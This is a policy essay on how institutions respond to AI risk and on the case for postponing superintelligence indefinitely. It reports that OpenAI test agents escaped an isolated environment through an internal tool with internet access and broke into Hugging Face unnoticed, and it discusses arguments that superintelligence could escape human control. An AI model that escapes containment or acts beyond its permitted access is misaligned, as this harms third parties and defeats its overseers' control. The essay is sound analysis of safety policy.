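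Toner thinks that even a well-used buffer could fail if several new threats arrived within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Adapting to misuse could still produce trained staff and reporting channels that would help in a transition, but nobody should expect to adapt after a superintelligence has escaped control.

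### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated computing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's employees had not directed the attack and did not know about it for several days. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. The table counts the days from 11 July to some of the later steps.

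| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the break-in began |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July | 5 |
| OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 9 |
| OpenAI announces stricter safeguards | 18 August | 38 |
| Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | 29 September | 80 |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | 128 |
| Congress passes a law on the most powerful AI models | not by 1 December | more than 143 |

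AI companies organised within days, mainly to protect themselves from new rules. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. By 24 July many companies had signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Three days later, dozens of companies announced an alliance to develop open-source security tools. Companies already had the kind of interests that, in Collingridge's dilemma, make a technology difficult to control late.

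In August OpenAI promised closer monitoring and better isolation of its networks, and disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

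Congress moved more slowly. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Six days later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the time to act before the November elections had essentially run out. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation.

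The accord of 29 September provides for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, he described what the companies signed as a "constitution" under which they would police themselves. If this incident was a warning, the president and the companies' critics interpreted it differently.

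### Which responses the break-in caused

OpenAI's August safeguards came after the break-in but may not have been caused by it. The company said they were not a direct response, according to *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face* (Сизов, 2026). It attributed them partly to the hacking abilities of its forthcoming model, Astra, and to the general pace of AI progress. OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting the measures as foresight, but Astra would probably have required stronger controls anyway.

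OpenAI's better isolation of its networks is easier to trace to the break-in, because the agents had escaped through an internal tool with internet access. OpenAI published an account of its safeguards on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, and that the incident showed that isolated environments are not enough by themselves.

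California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the response most clearly linked to the Hugging Face break-in. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the case centres on the break-in and that the state wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that the state also alleges at least 80 other incidents.

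The suit relies on general laws against public nuisance and unfair competition, so California did not have to pass an AI law first. It could act within 128 days because it already had the lawyers, courts and statutes, built up over decades for other reasons. This is some of the best evidence from 2026 that readiness can come from time as well as from visible danger.

Some of the federal proposals are older than the break-in. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill on the most powerful models in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces to a framework the company published the same month. Under this draft, the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if the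 model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. None of the incidents that the leading companies have recently disclosed caused harm on that scale.

An incident can still change the content of older proposals or how fast they move. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Obernolte, to expand the reporting of safety incidents. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

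### What has happened since October

On 3 November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question didn't separate concern about AI from concern about data centres. Communities also voted on dozens of measures to restrict data centres. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) attributes those local votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so they may be weak evidence of support for safety rules.

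More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. The caucus plans to investigate when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, and to advise Congress on a response. This adds a little capacity to deal with events like those of the summer. Other plans have met resistance inside Congress. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work from their own committees.

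Votes are another obstacle. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* points out that a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, while overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives from January, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

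The adaptation buffer may be shorter than that. Perrigo writes that open models are widely believed to be three to six months behind the ones that attacked Hugging Face. If so, anyone might be able to download a comparable system between October 2026 and January 2027, before the new Congress could realistically pass a law.

Private companies can adapt without one. Hugging Face has expanded its monitoring and now replaces its administrators' access tokens more often, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. But at least nine platforms for AI developers reported break-ins in October, although the July incident had been visible to all of them. Hugging Face's policy director admits that not every platform can afford such monitoring.

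### Readiness that falls, and concern that may fade

Institutions can also become less ready as a technology advances. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. AI systems were visibly improving at the time, which can make rivals more anxious to keep up as well as more cautious.

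The European Union has postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028. According to the National Law Review, the change took effect on 27 July, two weeks after the break-in. The European Commission had proposed it the previous November, partly because the technical standards that companies would need were late, so the break-in neither caused nor prevented the delay. The rules mainly concern uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and have little direct bearing on superintelligence. But the delay shows that setting a legal deadline does not by itself produce the capacity to meet it.

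Opinion surveys can measure attention, the step before a decision. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time in Chapman University's 2026 annual survey of Americans' fears. Fear that AI would harm the political process ranked third, and fear that it would harm the economy ranked seventh. The university collected the answers in the spring, so much of the concern came before the break-in. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) described a further rise, which could reflect the break-in, warnings from technology leaders or disputes over data centres.

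Polls that ask different questions are a poor guide to changes in opinion. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. In the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. People can be concerned about a risk without thinking it high, so the wording probably explains most of the gap. In the October poll, 73% also saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems. The break-in illustrated that danger, but we could tell whether it changed anyone's mind only if the same question had been asked before July.

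The polls suggest that attention is no longer the main obstacle. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the public wants development slowed but not stopped. In an October poll covered by Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), people had little confidence in either party to manage AI, and there was still no federal AI law.

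If people get used to incidents, attention may fade before anyone acts on it. In the Chapman survey, people who use AI a lot worry about it less, which may be a sign of this. Marketplace's correspondent could not tell from the data whether using AI makes people trust it or people who already trust it use it more. None of these polls shows concern falling as incidents accumulate, but most of them cover only a few months after July.

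### Telling time from visibility

In 2026, time passed, AI became more capable and the number of known incidents grew, all at once, so it is impossible to tell from that year's events which of these makes institutions more ready. A better test would be to track what institutions can actually do over several years. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of a society's ability to cope with shocks from advanced AI. Governments could also count the inspectors able to test a powerful model, and use regular drills to measure how long it takes to halt one.

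If readiness depends on time, these measures should improve during quiet years, at about the same pace in countries that have had incidents and countries that have not. If it depends on what people can see, the measures should stay flat in quiet years, jump after an incident or a striking demonstration, and perhaps decline as the memory fades. Comparing countries would be an imperfect test because people also hear about incidents in other countries. Measurement also has to begin before the next incident, to provide a baseline for judging its effect.

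By requiring companies to disclose what their unreleased systems can do, governments could test more directly whether seeing AI capabilities makes institutions prepare faster. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so the public could not judge its abilities beforehand. If disclosure does speed up preparation, a delay could improve readiness without anyone building a more dangerous system.

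## The case for postponing superintelligence indefinitely

Most of the delays considered so far last months, years or decades, and someone with the right figures could calculate when they should end. Some campaigners and researchers want governments to prohibit superintelligence without setting an end date. They largely agree about what should happen now but disagree about what, if anything, should end the prohibition.

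### Never, not yet and not for generations

The strictest position is that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes close to it, because he argues that humans could never keep such a system under control.

Others want the prohibition to last until stated conditions are met. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories call for a ban that would end only when scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports building it. The institute had collected 71,390 signatures by its latest count, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October and listed the political strategist Steve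 Bannon among the supporters. Someone who expects a scientific consensus within twenty years can sign the same text as someone who thinks it will never come.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would stop dangerous advances until AI development "can proceed without these risks", namely extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse. Read literally, this condition is stricter than the Statement's, because no powerful technology is ever free of the risk of misuse.

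Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, but they appear to favour building superintelligence eventually. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that the alignment problem does not look "fundamentally unsolvable" to them. They would first shut down the leading AI companies. They think several next steps deserve investment, and their favourite is using biotechnology to raise some people's intelligence one or two steps above Einstein's. Many such researchers might solve the problem given years or decades. If enhancement has to begin with embryos, the first of these researchers would need about 25 years to grow up and train, so the delay would probably last more than a generation.

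### What the argument needs

The case for indefinite postponement makes four claims:

- A launch in the near future would very probably end in catastrophe.
- The preparation that anyone can now foresee would not make it safe enough.
- A world without superintelligence can keep its other dangers low.
- Governments can make a prohibition hold.

The claims about the launch concern the risk-reduction curve, and the claims about the world without a launch concern λ and u. The case for indefinite postponement needs both pairs of claims. If preparation achieves nothing and a launch has a 50% chance of success, it is best to launch at once if u is zero and never to launch if u is above 0.5. Pessimism about research therefore supports a permanent ban only if combined with some optimism about life without the technology.

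### The danger of a launch, now and later

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty, catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods. The main reason for this view is that developers train their systems instead of designing them, and cannot reliably tell what goals a system has acquired. Many AI researchers share the worry but put the risk much lower. In the survey that Jones cites, the median answer was 5% or 10%.

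A high risk today is only weak support for postponing superintelligence indefinitely. With Binder's figures (a background hazard of 0.1% a year, a risk that falls at 10% a year and u = 0), humanity should wait until the risk is about 1%, which takes 46 years from a starting risk of 95% and 16 years from 5%. Both sides of the survey should therefore support a substantial delay, but neither has a reason to make it indefinite unless the risk falls far more slowly than Binder assumes.

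Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk falls more slowly, mainly because humans are not clever enough to judge reliably whether they have solved alignment. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who were often sure they had found a way to make gold.

Suppose one proposed solution in a hundred works, and experts approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved proposal then has only an 8% chance of working. If more careful experts approved only 0.1% of the bad ones, the chance would be 90%. If the first group spent more years on research, they would produce more proposals, but their approval would be no more reliable. A consensus among them would also be weak evidence of safety, which casts doubt on the Statement's condition.

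Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that AI could do the work instead. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its proposal. Chen and colleagues tested automated researchers that reduced specific faults in small models, and a hidden test confirmed the reductions. This is some evidence against the argument, but people already knew how to measure those faults.

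The plan to enhance human intelligence is a kind of preparation, so Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the right preparation would lower the risk. They are very unsure whether the plan would work. They also admit that a small group of exceptionally clever people in charge of superintelligence might try to seize power, but they think careful selection and well-designed institutions could deal with that.

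Yampolskiy's claim is stronger, because it implies that preparation is useless as long as people want to stay in control. He relies partly on results in computer science, such as the proof that no single procedure can determine how every possible program will behave. He also argues that people cannot predict in detail what a much more intelligent agent will do. If he is right, the risk floor f is close to 100%, and the rule that compares 1 − f with u implies that nobody should ever launch superintelligence unless a world without it is worth almost nothing.

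However, the proof covers all possible programs, and engineers can choose to build only programs of a kind they can check. People can also tolerate some lack of control. Nobody can prove that an airliner will never crash, yet passengers accept the risk because it is small. And a system that humans could not control might still share their goals. Yampolskiy's arguments give good reason to doubt any claim of perfect safety, but they do not show that the risk cannot fall from 50% to 1%.

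### Whether humanity can afford to wait

Binder's model is the most direct challenge to a permanent ban. If the background hazard never falls below some positive level and only a successful launch has lasting value, humanity should eventually attempt a launch, however dangerous, because otherwise it is certain to die out.

The result puts only a loose limit on the date. If a launch now has a 1% chance of success, Binder's upper limit on the wait is ln(100)/λ years, where λ is the annual hazard. That is about 460 years if the hazard is 1% a year, 4,600 if it is 0.1%, and 4.6 million if natural disasters are the only threat. Someone who accepts all of Binder's reasoning can still support a ban lasting many generations.

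The result also fails if people can reduce the hazard towards zero quickly enough. If the hazard starts at λ0 and falls exponentially at a rate a per year, the total future hazard is λ0/a, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−λ0/a). The value of never launching superintelligence is then this chance multiplied by the value of a secure future without it, measured as a fraction of the value of a successful launch. The table assumes an initial hazard of 0.1% a year and gives the highest risk at which launching today is better than never launching.

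| Background hazard | Chance of surviving indefinitely | Highest acceptable risk if a secure future without superintelligence is as good as a success | Highest acceptable risk if it is half as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 0% | anything below 100% | anything below 100% |
| Falls at 0.1% a year | 37% | 63% | 82% |
| Falls at 1% a year | 90% | 10% | 55% |
| Falls at 5% a year | 98% | 2% | 51% |

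Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the yearly risk of extinction falls fast enough for its sum over all future years to be finite. If the risk is 0.1% a year now, half that in a hundred years, a third of that in two hundred and so on, it approaches zero, but humanity still dies out eventually, though the chance of surviving a million years would be about 40%.

There is some reason to hope that the hazard will fall. Ord estimates that natural risks are tiny, so most of the danger comes from things that people do and could stop doing. Bostrom expects the opposite, because technologies other than AI will also become more powerful. If engineered diseases become easier to make every decade, a world that has given up superintelligence may need very good defences and surveillance just to keep its hazard constant.

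How good a secure future could be is just as uncertain. The draft treaty would preserve access to current, safe AI applications. One commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that people could still hope to become wiser and better coordinated without building superintelligence, since narrower AI tools could bring many of the benefits. If so, u could be high enough to justify a very long ban. Another commenter doubted that sensible leaders could keep projects such as human enhancement safe for many decades without some catastrophe elsewhere, in which case the background hazard would remain a problem whatever happens to AI.

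### Whether a prohibition can hold

If somebody secretly breaks a ban, the danger of a launch remains and becomes part of the background hazard. That launch may be more dangerous than a legal one because the builders have to hide.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI. Inspectors would track advanced chips and check what their owners do with them. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide. The research ban matters because better methods keep lowering the computation needed for a given ability. If that requirement falls threefold each year, a fixed limit on training is in effect 59,000 times looser after ten years.

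Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) judge in the published version of the treaty that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that progress in AI could make it less effective and the political will does not yet exist. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared the idea with past arms control agreements and acknowledged that dangerous AI work can be hard to distinguish from harmless work. The penalties he considered range from sanctions to destroying a violator's infrastructure.

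Some countries might also refuse to sign and keep developing AI on their own. MIRI argues that a coalition does not need every country as long as it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. That seems plausible while few companies can make the best chips, but less so after several decades, because countries outside the coalition would have strong reason to build their own factories.

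The longer a ban has to last, the more reliable it must be. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone evades it and launches a superintelligence, with a 90% chance of catastrophe if they do. The chance of catastrophe is then about 9% over ten years and 57% over a century. To keep the risk over a century below 10%, the yearly chance of evasion would have to be no more than about 1 in 850.

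A ban that starts with modest restrictions would be easier to negotiate. But in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares advise against measures that only preserve the option of a later shutdown, because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late. Their advice follows from their estimate of the danger, so governments that think the risk is 10% would have less reason to take it.

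### Forty years or 1,400

The best-known argument against indefinite delay is Bostrom's. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone will die without it too. He compares the 40 years that people now alive have left on average with the 1,400 that a successful superintelligence might give them. On these figures, launching immediately would lengthen lives on average as long as the risk that everyone dies is below 97%.

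Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. He points out that nobody fully controls the date and that attempts to change it have other effects. In the discussion below the paper, he adds that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on his simplest model. He claims only that the person-affecting standard may deserve some weight alongside others, not that it is correct.

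In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this disclaimer inadequate and accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey tactic", which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under criticism. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the discussion of future generations for later work. Bostrom had written about future generations for more than twenty years, but a policymaker who reads only the new paper would not know that.

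Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He expects that an average person, offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, would reject the offer with some astonishment, though he cites no survey. A commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that people mostly care about themselves and their living relatives, and cited research by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Both claims can be true, because people may care little about the distant future and still not want to gamble for a thousand-year life.

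Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should get a solid majority of the world's population to agree before they launch, which resembles the Statement's demand for public support. A delay also imposes deaths on people who have not agreed to it, including those who are dying now and would take the risk. But these people would have died anyway, whereas a failed launch would kill people who had chosen to go on living as they were.

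The 97% figure also depends on everyone receiving the longer life. The highest acceptable risk would fall to 77% if only one person in ten received it, and to 25% if only one in a hundred did. One commenter imagined the treatment going only to the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires. That would add about four and a half hours to the average life, which would justify a risk of about one in 80,000.

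Another commenter argued from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of people who die. The simple model then assigns the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and a certainty that 97% of people die so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the survivors of the second could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. His reply explains why the second plan seems repugnant, but it does not answer the point about descendants.

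The model also assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, based on a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the world's population a year. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so the constant rate overstates deaths during a short delay and eventually understates yearly deaths during a long one. If a launch today has a 50% chance of success, a year's delay at the actual death rate is worthwhile if it adds 0.3 percentage points to that chance, rather than the 1.2 required at the model's rate. If safety improves by one percentage point a year, as on McAleese's line, the best choice for people now alive then changes from launching at once to waiting, at least at first.

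Better medicine would also strengthen the case for delay. Several commenters complained that Bostrom did not estimate the chance of extending life without superintelligence, though he does consider what would follow if it happened. If ageing slowed by 90% within five years, people now alive would lose less by waiting fifty years for a launch than they would by waiting ten years at present. If ordinary medicine raised average remaining life to 400 years, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch would fall from 97% to 71%. Asked about preserving bodies at low temperature for later revival, Bostrom agreed that progress in this or in longevity medicine would favour a later launch, but he thought the social obstacles to preservation were formidable.

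Even without such advances, Bostrom's fuller models support delay for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares. One version assumes a 3% discount rate, a better life after success and some risk aversion. With a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 45 years. If the risk falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 294 years, by which time practically nobody now alive would be left to benefit.

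### Counting people who do not exist yet

Counting future generations can raise u, because humanity continues after the people now alive have died. Counting them also reduces the loss from delay. The 62 million people who die each year lose their chance of a much longer life, but humanity loses its chance only if a catastrophe happens during the wait.

People can compromise between the two standards. One commenter on Bostrom's paper supposed that everyone now alive would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, launching after eight months is best for people now alive and gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years, which cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. If people would give up half, every case in Bostrom's table allows a wait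 of at least 28 years.

The commenter's method uses the whole sacrifice, even if the last few years of waiting achieve little. Giving future generations a fixed share of the weight in the decision produces shorter delays. The next table uses the same risk, counts an immediate launch that is certain to succeed as 1 for each group, and sets u for humanity to zero.

| Weight given to humanity's long-run future | Best wait |
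|---|---|
| 0% | 8 months |
| 10% | 1.5 years |
| 50% | 7 years |
| 90% | 26 years |
| 100%, with natural hazards only | 94 years |

Giving even a small weight to future generations more than doubles the optimal delay, but only an overwhelming weight extends it beyond a generation, because a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year soon becomes small. Concern for future generations leads to a delay of centuries only if safety progress is also very slow, and to a permanent ban only if, in addition, u is high.

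### Bans that outlast their purpose

A prohibition might stay in force after superintelligence has become safe enough to build. Bostrom worries that a pause meant to be short could become a "permaban", either because a law makes it permanent or because governments keep extending it.

He suggests two ways this could happen. First, people often put far more weight on the immediate present than on any later time, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Ordinary discounting would explain that reluctance only at a rate of around 50% a minute. Leaders may likewise approve of a launch next year and then, when the year comes, prefer the year after. Second, if the members of the group in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new generation of leaders may have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

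If the risk falls exponentially with preparation time, a recommended wait of three years shrinks to two after one year, because the risk has fallen while the acceptable level stayed the same. The model therefore does not produce the endless delay that one commenter feared, in which the calculation would still give three years a year later. Endless postponement would come from leaders who fail to follow the plan.

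The risk that a delay becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. A company that pauses while it is ahead will start again when a rival catches up. A national moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom thinks it is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. A strict worldwide ban carries the greatest risk, since development could not continue anywhere. Bostrom also fears that the apparatus needed to enforce such a ban could lead to global tyranny. One commenter replied that the world already controls nuclear material and chemical weapons without totalitarian government, and that large data centres are no harder to control. That may be true of data centres today, but a ban on research would require much closer supervision of what people do.

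How much this danger should count depends mainly on today's risk. Let q0 be the chance of success now and q1 the chance of surviving until the ban ends as planned and then succeeding. If q1 is greater than both q0 and u, a ban is better than an immediate launch as long as the chance that it becomes permanent is below

(q1 − q0)/(q1 − u).

The table ignores other hazards during the ban.

| Risk today | Risk when the ban ends | Highest acceptable chance of permanence, u = 0 | Highest acceptable chance of permanence, u = 0.4 |
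|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 94% | any |
| 50% | 10% | 44% | 80% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 15% |
| 5% | 1% | 4% | 7% |

Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore reasonably give little weight to the possibility that a ban becomes permanent. But for someone who thinks the risk is 5%, a modest chance of permanence is a serious objection to a ban.

Supporters of a ban can reply that governments can lift it, whereas nobody can undo a premature launch. This reply is strong if governments really would lift the ban. Suppose that, once superintelligence is safe, they have only a 2% chance each year of ending the ban, so that it lasts another fifty years on average. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity loses only about 5% of its chance of success. People now alive, who face a hazard of 2.5% a year, lose 56% of theirs. Even an oppressive regime might only postpone the launch, as one commenter expected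 such a regime to collapse before very long without superintelligence to support it.

After the Asilomar conference, scientists and officials adopted strict precautions and relaxed them within a few years. Biologists wanted to return to their experiments, and they could test the danger on mice. But a ban on superintelligence might prevent the research needed to show that the ban was no longer necessary, and after several decades few people might still have the skills or the wish to resume.

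Governments could instead set the ban to lapse unless they renewed it. The ban would then be much less likely to become permanent, but companies could launch a dangerous system if governments failed to agree on a renewal in time.
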